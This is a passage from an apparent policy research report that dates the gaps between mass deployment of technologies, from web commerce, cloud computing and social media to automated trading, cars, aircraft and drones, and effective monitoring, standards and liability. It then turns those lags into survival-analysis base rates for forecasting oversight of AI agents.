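It is harder to tell whether compliance prevented thefts. Majka testified that Visa knew of no breach at an organisation that fully complied. But Visa judged compliance after a breach, when investigators were looking for gaps. It removed two payment processors, Heartland and RBS WorldPay, from its list of compliant companies only after thieves had broken into their systems.

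Liability for poor security is still the largest gap. US law had capped a credit-card holder's loss from unauthorised use at $50 since the early 1970s, so shoppers already had some protection when they began buying online. But no general rule settles who pays when a company's weak security exposes other data. After the TJX theft, Minnesota passed a law in May 2007 that put new security and liability obligations on merchants, and since 2020 Californians have been able to claim set damages for some breaches. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* concludes that software liability remains poorly defined and that contracts and private settlements decide most disputes.

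### Cloud computing

Amazon began renting out storage in March 2006 and virtual servers that August. Eurostat first counted cloud use in 2014, when 19% of EU firms with at least ten employees bought cloud services, and the share reached 41% in 2021. A logistic curve through those two points crosses 10% in the spring of 2009. Early adoption may well not have followed this curve, so the date could be off by two or three years.

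Cloud computing was subject to breach disclosure laws from the start, although legislators had written them with other businesses in mind. California's 2002 law also covered businesses that hold data on another's behalf, and required them to tell the data's owner about a breach immediately. By 2009 most states had similar laws, so the cloud had no monitoring lag for breaches of personal data. These laws did not cover outages or data lost without theft. The first major incident was of this kind. In October 2009, a server fault at a Microsoft subsidiary cut off owners of T-Mobile's Sidekick phone from the contacts and photographs they had stored online.

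The main US standard was created to avoid duplicate security reviews, not in response to that or any other incident. In December 2010 the federal government told its agencies to prefer cloud services, and it soon became clear that each agency would review the security of the same products separately. A White House budget office memorandum of 8 December 2011 created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), under which one security assessment could serve every agency. The programme started work in June 2012, and services that agencies already used had two years to comply.

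June 2014 is thus the earliest date for effective oversight by a standard, and it applies only to federal agencies. Even that date may be too early. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed 24 agencies in 2019 and found that 15 did not always use FedRAMP. One agency reported using 90 cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorised. Congress did not put the programme into statute until December 2022. Private companies that buy cloud services can ask for FedRAMP authorisation or one of several voluntary certificates, but they generally do not have to.

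The bank Capital One had moved much of its computing to Amazon's cloud. In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, exploited a badly configured firewall there. Thompson obtained the access credentials of the firewall's server and used them to copy files on about 106 million people. The bank learned of the breach four months later from an outsider's email and announced it within days of confirming it. Disclosure therefore worked roughly as legislators intended, but the bank's own monitoring failed to detect the breach.

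Liability fell on Capital One, the cloud customer. A US banking regulator fined the bank $80 million in 2020 for failing to assess the risks before it moved to the cloud, and the bank later settled with its own customers for $190 million. Cloud contracts usually make the client responsible for configuration. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has let financial supervisors directly inspect the cloud providers that banks depend on most, but it covers only the financial sector.

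### Connected devices

There is no clean adoption series for internet-connected cameras, video recorders and other household devices. A rough guess is that a tenth of American homes had one by mid-2014, but that date could be off by two years.

The first major incident came in September 2016, when attackers used Mirai, a program that took over internet-connected devices, to flood the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with traffic. Mirai scanned the internet for devices that accepted remote logins and tried about sixty factory-set combinations of username and password. The devices it logged in to formed a network under the attackers' control, which numbered roughly 600,000 at its peak. On 21 October, a Mirai attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for much of the day.

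California again passed the first law. The governor signed Senate Bill 327 on 28 September 2018, two years after the attack on Krebs, and it took effect on 1 January 2020. It required manufacturers to give each device a "reasonable" security feature. For devices that accept outside logins, manufacturers could comply by giving every unit a different password or by making the buyer choose one before first use. Both options directly addressed Mirai's method. The law did not require manufacturers to supply security updates, and private citizens could not sue under it.

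Britain began with a voluntary code in October 2018. Few manufacturers followed it, so Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and its security duties took effect on 29 April 2024. The Act bans shared default passwords. It also requires manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates, though they may choose a short period. It exempts laptops, cars and medical devices, among other products. The duties took effect about ten years after mass deployment and seven and a half years after Mirai. Neither Britain's law nor California's seems to have led to a prominent penalty so far, and without enforcement the entry in the sheet has to be treated as censored.

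The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in December 2024, goes much further. From 11 December 2027, when its main duties start, most products with digital elements sold in the EU must be secure by design and receive security updates, normally for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning of an attack on a flaw in their products, including those already on the market. The update requirements mostly do not cover existing products, so the older cameras and recorders will go on working without having to meet them.

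EU countries also have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a liability directive that treats software as a product, so that people harmed by defective software can claim compensation without proving negligence. A business whose website is knocked offline by other people's cameras will probably still find it hard to recover anything, because the directive compensates only individuals.

### Social media

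TechnoLlama, a blog on internet law, dates the rise of social media to around 2008, when about a quarter of American adults used it. A 10% threshold would put the start no later than August 2006, when Pew's surveys found 11% using it. The most important US rule, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, predates both, having taken effect on 8 February 1996. It provides that an online service is not to be treated as the publisher of what its users post. Congress was reacting to a 1995 ruling that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory message partly because it moderated its message boards. Ten years later, Section 230 protected companies that used algorithms to choose which posts each person saw.

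Social media had caused harm before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which newspapers broke on 17 March 2018, but this was the first case to prompt serious government action against a platform. An app that about 270,000 people installed had also collected data on their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people in all, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained it. Facebook had known about this since 2015. State breach laws were of little use because Facebook had allowed the app to access the data, and because those laws generally covered identifiers such as Social Security numbers, not lists of people's likes.

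The first penalties came under existing powers, as they had for spam. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking a 2012 privacy order. Germany already had a law aimed at social networks, the Network Enforcement Act, which responded to online hate speech and took effect in October 2017, before the scandal. It gave large platforms 24 hours to remove plainly illegal posts after a complaint and required them to report on how they handled complaints. The first fine under the act, €2 million against Facebook in July 2019, was for incomplete reporting.

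The EU passed the Digital Services Act partly because national laws like Germany's left platforms with different rules in each country. The Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to the rest since February 2024. The largest must assess the risks their services create, undergo outside audits and give researchers access to data. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for a misleading verification badge, an inadequate advertising archive and obstructing researchers. The last two failures limited what outsiders could see, so December 2025 is the date for monitoring, at least in Europe. Recommendation algorithms still have no agreed technical specification, and the Act continues to shield platforms from liability for illegal content they do not know about.

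In the United States, both parties want to change Section 230, but according to CSIS, Democrats want platforms to remove more content and Republicans want them to remove less. Change has come through the courts instead, though not consistently. In February 2025, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred a claim over the algorithms that had allegedly radicalised the gunman in the 2015 Charleston church shooting. Plaintiffs in California argued that features such as endless scrolling are a company's own design, not users' speech, and a Los Angeles judge let the argument go to trial. In March 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under a consumer-protection law. These verdicts may prove to be a turning point, but a jury's decision does not bind other courts.

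### The order in which the rules arrived

Web commerce has the clearest sequence. A private standard came first, in 2001, followed by a duty to disclose breaches in 2003 and later, in some states, a general duty to keep personal data reasonably secure. California's security duty took effect in January 2005, eighteen months after its disclosure duty, while Alabama had neither until 2018. Cloud computing followed roughly the same path, except that existing disclosure laws already applied to it. Private bodies published security guidance from 2009, and direct legal duties on providers came last.

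This order has a plausible explanation. Card networks and their banks lost money to fraud and could fine or exclude merchants, so they had a reason to write a standard and the power to impose it. Disclosure laws usually come next because they are easy to pass. They leave the product alone and require only a notice when something goes wrong. Product duties require a legislature to define "secure", and manufacturers will fight over the definition.

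Connected devices don't follow this pattern. Product duties took effect in California in 2020 and in Britain in 2024, but a general duty to report attacks came only in September 2026. This is probably because a camera that Mirai had taken over usually kept working, while the harm fell on websites that had no dealings with its owner or manufacturer. No company in Visa's position was losing money, and notifying the owner would have achieved little.

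The liability rule for social media predated the platforms and protected them, which probably lengthened the lag in oversight. The cloud also inherited an older rule, but that rule shortened the lag. Before assuming that oversight of a new technology starts from nothing, it is therefore worth checking which existing laws already apply and whom they favour.

The table shows lags under the strict test for effective oversight as of December 2026, rounded to the nearest year. A plus sign marks a censored case, for which the table gives the minimum lag, rounded down.

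| Platform | Kind of oversight | End date used | Lag from mass deployment | Lag from first major incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web commerce | Monitoring | December 2006, breach laws in 34 states (July 2018 for all 50) | 7 (19) | 7 (18) |
| Web commerce | Standards | October 2007, most large merchants meet PCI DSS | 8 | 8 |
| Web commerce | Liability | None for weak security in general | 27+ | 26+ |
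| Cloud computing | Monitoring | Breach laws already in force, personal data only | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud computing | Standards | June 2014, FedRAMP, federal agencies only | 5 | 5 |
| Cloud computing | Liability | None, contracts decide | 17+ | 17+ |
| Connected devices | Monitoring | None, EU reporting began September 2026 | 12+ | 10+ |
| Connected devices | Standards | None, rules in force but no prominent penalty | 12+ | 10+ |
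| Connected devices | Liability | None | 12+ | 10+ |
| Social media | Monitoring | December 2025, first Digital Services Act fine, EU only | 19 | 8 |
| Social media | Standards | None | 20+ | 8+ |
| Social media | Liability | None, US verdicts of March 2026 not binding elsewhere | 20+ | 8+ |

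## Collecting timelines from automated trading, cars and aircraft

Web shops, cloud services and social networks grew up without a regulator of their own. Automated trading had one from the start, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had supervised American stock markets since 1934. Cars and aircraft were in use for decades before the US government created an agency to regulate them. These cases show that an established regulator can impose a simple measure very quickly and still take more than a decade over a complicated one.

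### The growth of automated trading

An automated trading system is a program that sends orders to an exchange without a person approving each one. The fastest users are high-frequency traders, firms that buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to hold almost nothing overnight. Few firms trade this way, so the sensible threshold for mass deployment is 10% of trading volume rather than of firms. Industry estimates put high-frequency trading at about a fifth of US share volume in 2005 and about 60% in 2009. A logistic curve through those two points crosses 10% in late 2003, but the estimates are rough and the date could be off by two years.

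Regulation encouraged the growth. A rule that the SEC adopted in 2005 required trading venues to route orders to the one displaying the best price (XBRL International, *SEC moves to rescind core Regulation NMS rules*, 2026). The rule applied only to prices that a computer could trade against immediately, so exchanges that still relied on floor traders hurried to automate.

### The flash crash and the emergency brake

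The first major incident was the crash of 6 May 2010, which began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report on the crash at length but mislabels the report's Eastern times as Central.

- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aims to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
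- **2:41 p.m.** High-frequency traders, who have bought many of the contracts, start selling them. The E-mini loses more than 5% in the next four and a half minutes.
- **2:45:28 p.m.** The program has sold about 35,000 contracts. Orders to buy fewer than 1,050 remain, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds.
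- **2:45:33 p.m.** Trading resumes, prices steady and the E-mini soon begins to rise.
- **2:51 p.m.** The program stops, having gone on selling into a rising market, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.
- **3:00 p.m.** Since 2:40, investors have made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 separate securities at prices at least 60% away from where they stood at 2:40.
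- **3:08 p.m.** The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price.

The volume target made things worse because the program sold faster as trading volume rose, and high-frequency traders were raising volume by passing the same contracts among themselves. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders did not change how they traded as prices fell. But the combined net holdings of all short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

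The five-second pause worked in the futures market, but individual stocks had no equivalent that applied across exchanges. Market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a large fall, were introduced after the 1987 crash, but none triggered on 6 May. The Dow Jones index fell just over 9% at its worst, short of the 10% threshold, and even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading that late in the day. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC approves halts for S&P 500 stocks after 10% swings* (2010), the plunge wiped out $862 billion in 20 minutes.

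The remedy was a circuit breaker for single stocks. HousingWire dates the proposal to 18 May, 12 days after the crash. The SEC (2010) approved it on 10 June, 35 days after the crash, and expected exchanges to begin using it the next day. If a stock moved 10% or more within five minutes, every US exchange had to pause trading in it for five minutes. At first the rule covered only S&P 500 stocks and ran as a pilot until December. On 10 September the SEC (2010) extended it to Russell 1000 stocks and certain exchange-traded funds. By August 2011 it covered all listed stocks.

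This was quick because the exchanges already knew how to halt trading, the SEC already had authority over them, and regulators did not need to know what had caused the crash. Running the rule as a pilot also let regulators adjust the thresholds later. *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010) announced the full report only on 1 October, so regulators took almost five months to explain 36 minutes of trading. Their explanation was incomplete. In April 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating E-mini prices on the day of the crash, and he later pleaded guilty.

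### Knight Capital and the rules for trading firms

A circuit breaker reacts to prices and does not stop a faulty program from sending orders. The SEC's market access rule dealt with that problem. Some brokers had let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name with no checks. The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, before the flash crash, and adopted it that November. From July 2011, it required brokers to run automated checks on each order before it reached the market, including checks against preset financial limits.

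The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost control of its software. The SEC (2013) traced the fault to 2005, when Knight moved a section of code in its order-routing system and so broke a function it no longer meant to use but left in place. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly, and on 1 August certain customer orders triggered the broken function. The router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

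In the first 45 minutes of trading, Knight sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of 74 others, as Courthouse News reports from the SEC's order. It lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that identified an error in the router, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight had reviewed its controls mainly by listing the ones it had and confirming that they worked as intended, and it paid too little attention to what might happen if the router malfunctioned.

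Knight paid a $12 million penalty in October 2013, the first under the market access rule. Its trading loss was a much larger punishment. Exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, and Finextra notes that a group of investors saved the firm from bankruptcy before it merged with a competitor. Ordinary trading rules already bound the firm to its trades, so liability for a firm's own faulty orders had no lag. Investors who sold at absurd prices during the flash crash were less well protected. Exchanges cancelled only trades that were at least 60% away from the earlier price, so anyone who had sold at 50% below it generally had to bear the loss.

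October 2013 is the best date for when oversight by a standard became effective, because by then the rule was in force, covered all brokers with direct market access and had led to a penalty. The rule is loose as a technical specification, since it lists the kinds of check that brokers need but lets each broker choose its own limits.

Later rules filled some of the gaps. The SEC adopted Regulation SCI in November 2014, and most of the affected organisations had to comply from November 2015. The regulation requires exchanges and clearing houses to test their systems and backups and to report serious failures, but it doesn't cover brokers such as Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

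The EU regulated trading firms more directly through MiFID II, a revision of its main law on financial markets. It adopted the law in 2014 but postponed its start by a year, to 3 January 2018, more than seven and a half years after the flash crash. Firms that trade by algorithm must notify their regulator, test their programs and have a "kill" function that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. They must also monitor trading as it happens, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. A committee of the European Parliament had wanted every order to stay open for at least half a second, which would have ended much high-frequency trading. The final law left this out after heavy lobbying from exchanges and trading firms.

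### The consolidated audit trail

Regulators took so long to explain the flash crash partly because no single record covered all the markets. They had separate audit trails for particular exchanges and had to merge data in different formats by hand. On 26 May 2010, eight days after the circuit breaker was proposed, the SEC proposed a single record of every order, change, cancellation and trade in US stocks and options, now known as the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). *Government in the Dark*, by the securities industry trade association SIFMA, describes CAT as a response to the flash crash. The crash must have added urgency, but the SEC can hardly have developed such a large proposal from nothing in the twenty days after it.

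SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017) gives most of the dates that followed:

| Step | Date | Years since the flash crash |
|---|---|---|
| SEC proposes the audit trail | May 2010 | 0.1 |
| SEC adopts the rule | July 2012 | 2.2 |
| Exchanges submit a first plan | September 2014 | 4.4 |
| Exchanges replace it with a second plan | February 2015 | 4.8 |
| SEC approves the plan | November 2016 | 6.5 |
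| Exchanges choose a contractor, Thesys | January 2017 | 6.7 |
| They replace Thesys with FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body | February 2019 | 8.8 |
| Brokers begin reporting in phases | Mid-2020 | 10.1 |
| Exchanges report that the system is complete | July 2024 | 14.2 |

Under the approved plan, even the smallest brokers were to be reporting by November 2019, so the system was finished more than four and a half years late. Much of the delay came from the SEC's decision to have competing exchanges design, build and pay for the system jointly, because they had to agree with one another and then with the brokers who would supply most of the data. Trading also grew far more than planned. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) compares an expected 14.6 trillion records a year with 154 trillion events in 2024. The estimated running cost was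 $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The budget for 2026 is about $156 million.

Regulators can use the finished CAT to reconstruct a crash but not to stop one, because firms have until 8 a.m. on the next trading day to report. After objections over privacy and data security, the SEC let the exchanges remove customers' names, addresses and birth years. To find out who placed an order, regulators still use a request system from the late 1980s that CAT should largely have replaced.

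CAT's future is uncertain too. In November 2026 the SEC proposed rescinding the rule that created it, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) explains that the SEC would take over the audit trail from 29 exchanges and associations, and that firms would go on reporting substantially the same data. But Congress would pay for it, so its budget would depend on each year's appropriations. The record sheet dates CAT's milestone to July 2024, or to mid-2020 on a looser test, and a future Congress could in effect undo it under either test by cutting the funding.

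### Cars

Karl Benz patented a petrol-driven car in 1886. In September 1899, an electric taxi struck and killed Henry Bliss in New York, the first widely reported death from a car in the United States. American use reached the 10% threshold in about 1915, when owners had registered some 2.3 million cars and the country had roughly 22 or 23 million households.

States began by registering cars. New York required registration in 1901, and by 1918 every state issued number plates, a basic form of monitoring that let the police identify a car's owner. The federal government did not start collecting detailed records of every fatal crash until 1975.

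Liability came next, through a court. Donald MacPherson was driving his Buick when the wooden spokes of one wheel broke and the car threw him out. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another company. Manufacturers then usually owed a duty of care only to their direct customers, here the dealer, unless the product was dangerous by nature, like a poison. In March 1916, in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.*, New York's highest court held that a manufacturer owes the duty to anyone it can expect to use the product, if careless construction would make the product dangerous. Buick had to pay because it could have found the defect by inspecting the wheel.

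The ruling came within about a year of mass deployment and needed no new statute, but it bound only New York. Other states adopted the principle one at a time. A reasonable date for wide coverage is 1934, when the American Law Institute included the principle in its influential summary of US injury law. Some states did not adopt it until decades later.

A right to sue does little good if the person at fault cannot pay. Massachusetts was the first state to make liability insurance compulsory for car owners, from January 1927, and no other state followed for thirty years. Britain required it nationally from January 1931, when there was roughly one car for every eleven households, so the requirement came slightly before cars reached mass deployment on the 10% test.

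Safety standards for the car itself took far longer. Manufacturers, police and many safety campaigners blamed accidents on bad driving, so states concentrated on licences and speed limits. In his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the lawyer Ralph Nader accused manufacturers of selling cars they knew to be dangerous. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, a year in which about 50,000 Americans died on the roads. The Act created a federal safety agency, and the first standards applied to new cars from January 1968. Older cars stayed on the road, so, judging by annual sales, cars built to the standards did not make up half of the total until about 1973.

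### Aircraft

The Wright brothers first flew in December 1903, and the first passenger to die in an aeroplane crash was Thomas Selfridge in September 1908. Britain banned civil flying during the First World War and allowed it again in May 1919, under regulations that required registered aircraft, licensed pilots and certificates of airworthiness for passenger planes. Daily flights between London and Paris began that August. In British passenger aviation, regulation therefore came closer to delaying deployment than to trailing it. The Air Navigation Act of 1920 also made an aircraft's owner pay for damage on the ground even if nobody had been negligent.

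The United States had no federal aviation rules until the Air Commerce Act of May 1926. Before then, touring stunt pilots flew surplus military aircraft at country fairs, often with fatal results. The aviation industry asked for regulation because it believed the public would not buy tickets without it. The Act put the Department of Commerce in charge of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and publishing the causes of accidents, and the detailed rules took effect at the end of that year.

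Federal oversight of US aviation probably preceded mass deployment by well over a decade. The Air Commerce Act passed in 1926, and the share of Americans who had ever flown probably did not reach a tenth until some time in the 1940s. Even in 1929, US airlines carried only about 170,000 passengers in a country of more than 120 million people. The usual figure for the lag, 23 years, is counted from the first flight to the Act, and almost nobody was flying for most of that time.

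### Drones and driverless cars

Consumer drones entered airspace that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had regulated since 1958, but a 2012 law barred the agency from writing new rules for model aircraft flown as a hobby. In January 2015 a small drone crashed on the White House lawn. That December the FAA began requiring owners to register drones weighing more than 250 grams, and a hobbyist sued. A federal appeals court struck down the requirement for hobbyists in May 2017, and Congress restored it seven months later.

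Registration doesn't identify a drone in flight, so the FAA wrote a remote identification rule that requires drones to broadcast their identity, their position and the location of their control station or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up the signal. The FAA published the rule in January 2021, and operators had to comply from September 2023, but the agency held off enforcement until 16 March 2024. Even that date is too early for working oversight, since the US Government Accountability Office found in June 2024 that police forces had little knowledge of how to use the signals. The start of mass deployment is also uncertain. In 2017 Pew Research Center found that 8% of Americans owned a drone, so mass deployment began no earlier than about 2018, if it has begun at all.

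Driverless cars remain well below the threshold because they make up far less than 1% of US vehicles. The first major incident was in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In June 2021 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, ordered companies to report crashes that involved automated driving. At first, they had to report the most serious crashes within a day. NHTSA needed no new law for this because it already had the power to demand information about possible safety defects.

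In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in September 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty under the order.

No US federal safety standard tests the driving software itself. Britain has gone furthest in settling liability in advance. Under a 2018 law, in force since April 2021, the insurer of a self-driving car must first compensate crash victims and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

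### What an established regulator changes

The SEC and NHTSA moved fastest when they could use existing powers to order a few companies to do something straightforward. The SEC's audit trail took longer than its circuit breaker because thousands of firms had to report in a common format and competing exchanges had to share the cost. An existing regulator may also have to wait for a legislature, as the FAA did with drones. Early American aviation had no regulator, but rules arrived before most people had flown because the industry thought they would help it sell tickets. Car manufacturers could sell millions of cars without federal safety standards, so they had no such reason to ask for them. An industry's need for public confidence may therefore matter as much as whether a regulator already exists, although one contrast between two industries is weak evidence. The comparison with AI agents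 also depends on how closely they resemble trading systems.

### Why counting from invention exaggerates the lag

The US car safety law came 80 years after Benz's patent and 51 years after the mass deployment of cars. Britain made car insurance compulsory 45 years after the patent, but with no lag behind mass deployment. American aviation law came 23 years after the invention of the aeroplane, but before its mass deployment.

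Counting a lag from a technology's invention includes the years it took to become cheap and reliable, which don't reflect how slowly governments acted. This can add many years, since Comin and Mestieri found that technologies arrived in a country an average of 42 years after their invention. Suppose two technologies each come under effective oversight five years after reaching 10% of the population, but one took thirty years to get there and the other took two. The lags from invention are 35 years and seven, although the institutions were equally prompt. A forecaster who applied the 35-year lag to a technology that spreads as fast as AI agents would overestimate the delay, because most of those years were spent reaching 10% of the population.

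Measuring the lag from mass deployment ignores early harm to small groups. Pilots, passengers and spectators died in American flying accidents for eighteen years before federal rules existed, yet the lag measured this way is zero. Measuring from the first major incident helps to correct for this.

The table applies the same test and rounding as the one for computing platforms. "Before" means that oversight was effective before use reached 10%.

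| Technology (US) | Kind of oversight | End date used | Lag from mass deployment | Lag from first major incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated trading | Monitoring, emergency stop only | August 2011, pauses cover all listed stocks (June 2010 for the S&P 500) | 8 (7) | 1 (0) |
| Automated trading | Monitoring, full record | July 2024, audit trail complete (mid-2020 for first broker reports) | 21 (17) | 14 (10) |
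| Automated trading | Standards | October 2013, first penalty under the market access rule | 10 | 3 |
| Automated trading | Liability | Existing rules, a firm's own trades only | 0 | 0 |
| Cars | Monitoring | 1918, number plates in every state | 3 | 19 |
| Cars | Standards | About 1973, half of cars in use meet federal standards | 58 | 74 |
| Cars | Liability | About 1934, manufacturers' duty of care widely accepted | 19 | 35 |
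| Aircraft | Monitoring and standards | End of 1926, federal rules in force | Before | 18 |
| Aircraft | Liability | Existing negligence law | Before | 0 |
| Consumer drones | Monitoring | March 2024, FAA begins enforcing remote identification | 6 at most | 9 |
| Consumer drones | Standards | None for general airworthiness | Unknown | 11+ |
| Consumer drones | Liability | Existing negligence law | Before | 0 |
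| Driverless cars | Monitoring | September 2024, first penalty for incomplete crash reports | Before | 7 |
| Driverless cars | Standards | None for driving software | Not started | 8+ |
| Driverless cars | Liability | Existing negligence and product law | Before | 0 |

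## Turning the timelines into base rates

Counting junk email, the record sheet now covers ten technologies. Their lags from mass deployment range from zero to 58 years, and eight of the entries are still open. A base rate summarizes how often, or how soon, an outcome occurred in a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to forecast from. Taking the median of only the finished lags gives answers that are too short.

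### The outside view

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished singular information, which describes the case itself, from distributional information, which describes how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the plot and author are singular information, and the sales of similar novels are distributional. They found that people rely mostly on singular information, even when they have little of it. This makes plans too optimistic, because each possible delay looks unlikely while the chance of at least one may be large. Their remedy, now usually called the outside view, is to ask how long similar projects normally take.

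Kahneman learned this from a textbook on judgement that he was helping to write for Israeli high schools. Everyone on the team wrote down how long it would take to finish, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar groups had fared, as he recalls in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023). About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert also rated the team slightly below average. The team took eight more years to finish, and schools rarely used the textbook.

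Leaving out the 40% of groups that never finished lowers the median. If the other groups' times were spread evenly between seven and ten years, their median was 8.5 years, but it took 9.5 years for half of all the groups to finish. Leaving out unfinished oversight lags has the same effect, and the share of unfinished lags is even higher for liability.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes how the British government made the outside view a routine procedure. The forecaster picks a class of past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes and places the new project in it. Flyvbjerg estimated cost overruns from 172 road projects and 46 rail projects. A promoter who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget must add 32% to the estimate for a road and 57% for a railway.

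The same scheme shows how much depends on the choice of class. It treats a guided bus on wheels as a road project and a guided bus on tracks as a rail project, so a £100 million guided bus project needs a budget of either £132 million or £157 million, depending on its class. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that every major interpretation of probability faces some version of this problem, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief.

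Choosing a reference class is even harder for new technologies, as Flyvbjerg concedes. *Inside Outside View* summarises a dispute between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson thinks that people who forecast the future should look for a class of similar cases instead of trying to picture events. Yudkowsky replies that this leads to "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on the class that suits it. The objection is strong when the class is ten technologies as different as spam and aeroplanes. Kahneman's advice is to try more than one class and to think harder if they disagree, which at least makes the problem visible.

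### Counting the unfinished cases

Medical researchers have a standard method for waiting times when some of the waits are not over. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain it with cancer trials, in which some patients are still alive when the study closes. Those patients are censored cases, like the open entries on the record sheet, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate uses them for as long as they last:

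S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all event times up to t

In a trial, S(t) is the probability of surviving beyond time t. Here it is the probability that effective oversight is still missing t years after mass deployment. At each event time, n is the number of cases without effective oversight just beforehand, and d is the number that gain it at that time. The median is the time at which S(t) reaches 0.5.

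Standards make a good worked example because they have both finished and unfinished cases. Aircraft count as zero, because effective oversight came before mass deployment. Email's 29 years run from the first mass mailings. Driverless cars have not reached mass deployment and drones have no reliable start date, so neither has a lag to enter. That leaves eight cases:

| Lag in years | Technology | Still waiting (n) | Ended (d) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
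|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Aircraft | 8 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 5 | Cloud computing | 7 | 1 | 0.857 | 0.750 |
| 8 | Web commerce | 6 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.625 |
| 10 | Automated trading | 5 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| 12+ | Connected devices | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 20+ | Social media | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 29 | Email | 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 58 | Cars | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

S(t) reaches 0.5 at ten years and stays there until year 29, so any time in between could serve as the median. The median is commonly taken as the midpoint, 19.5 years, although no technology in the class had a lag close to that.

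Without connected devices and social media, the two unfinished cases, the lags are 0, 5, 8, 10, 29 and 58 years. Their median is nine years, less than half the median for all eight cases. Four of the six (67%) had effective standards within ten years, compared with 50% when the unfinished cases are included.

Leaving out unfinished cases either shortens the median or leaves it unchanged. Including an unfinished case adds one to n at every event that happens while it is waiting and adds nothing to d, so each factor 1 − d/n gets larger or stays the same, and so does S(t). Bouaziz reports in *The effect of ignoring censoring in survival analysis* that students new to the subject often propose estimates that ignore censoring, and that these also perform poorly in simulations.

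The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that a case still waiting today has the same prospects as any other that waited as long, which probably holds for few of these technologies. For example, connected devices mainly lack a prominent penalty, whereas social media has no agreed specification. The method also can't distinguish a slow case from one that will never end.

### The base rates

The table shows the same calculation for all three kinds of oversight. All figures are in years from mass deployment, and the 80% range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the Kaplan–Meier curve.

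| Kind of oversight | Cases (unfinished) | Median of finished cases | Kaplan–Meier median | 80% range | Kaplan–Meier median, zero lags excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 9 (1) | 4.5 | 6 | 0 to 21 | 13 |
| Standards | 8 (2) | 9 | 19.5 | 0 to 58 | 29 |
| Liability | 10 (5) | 0 | 19 | 0 to no upper limit | Not reached |

The 80% ranges are very wide because there are too few cases to support much narrower ones. If nine finished cases and a tenth all came from the same distribution, the tenth would have an 80% chance of falling between the shortest and the longest of the nine. An 80% range from nine cases therefore runs from the shortest to the longest.

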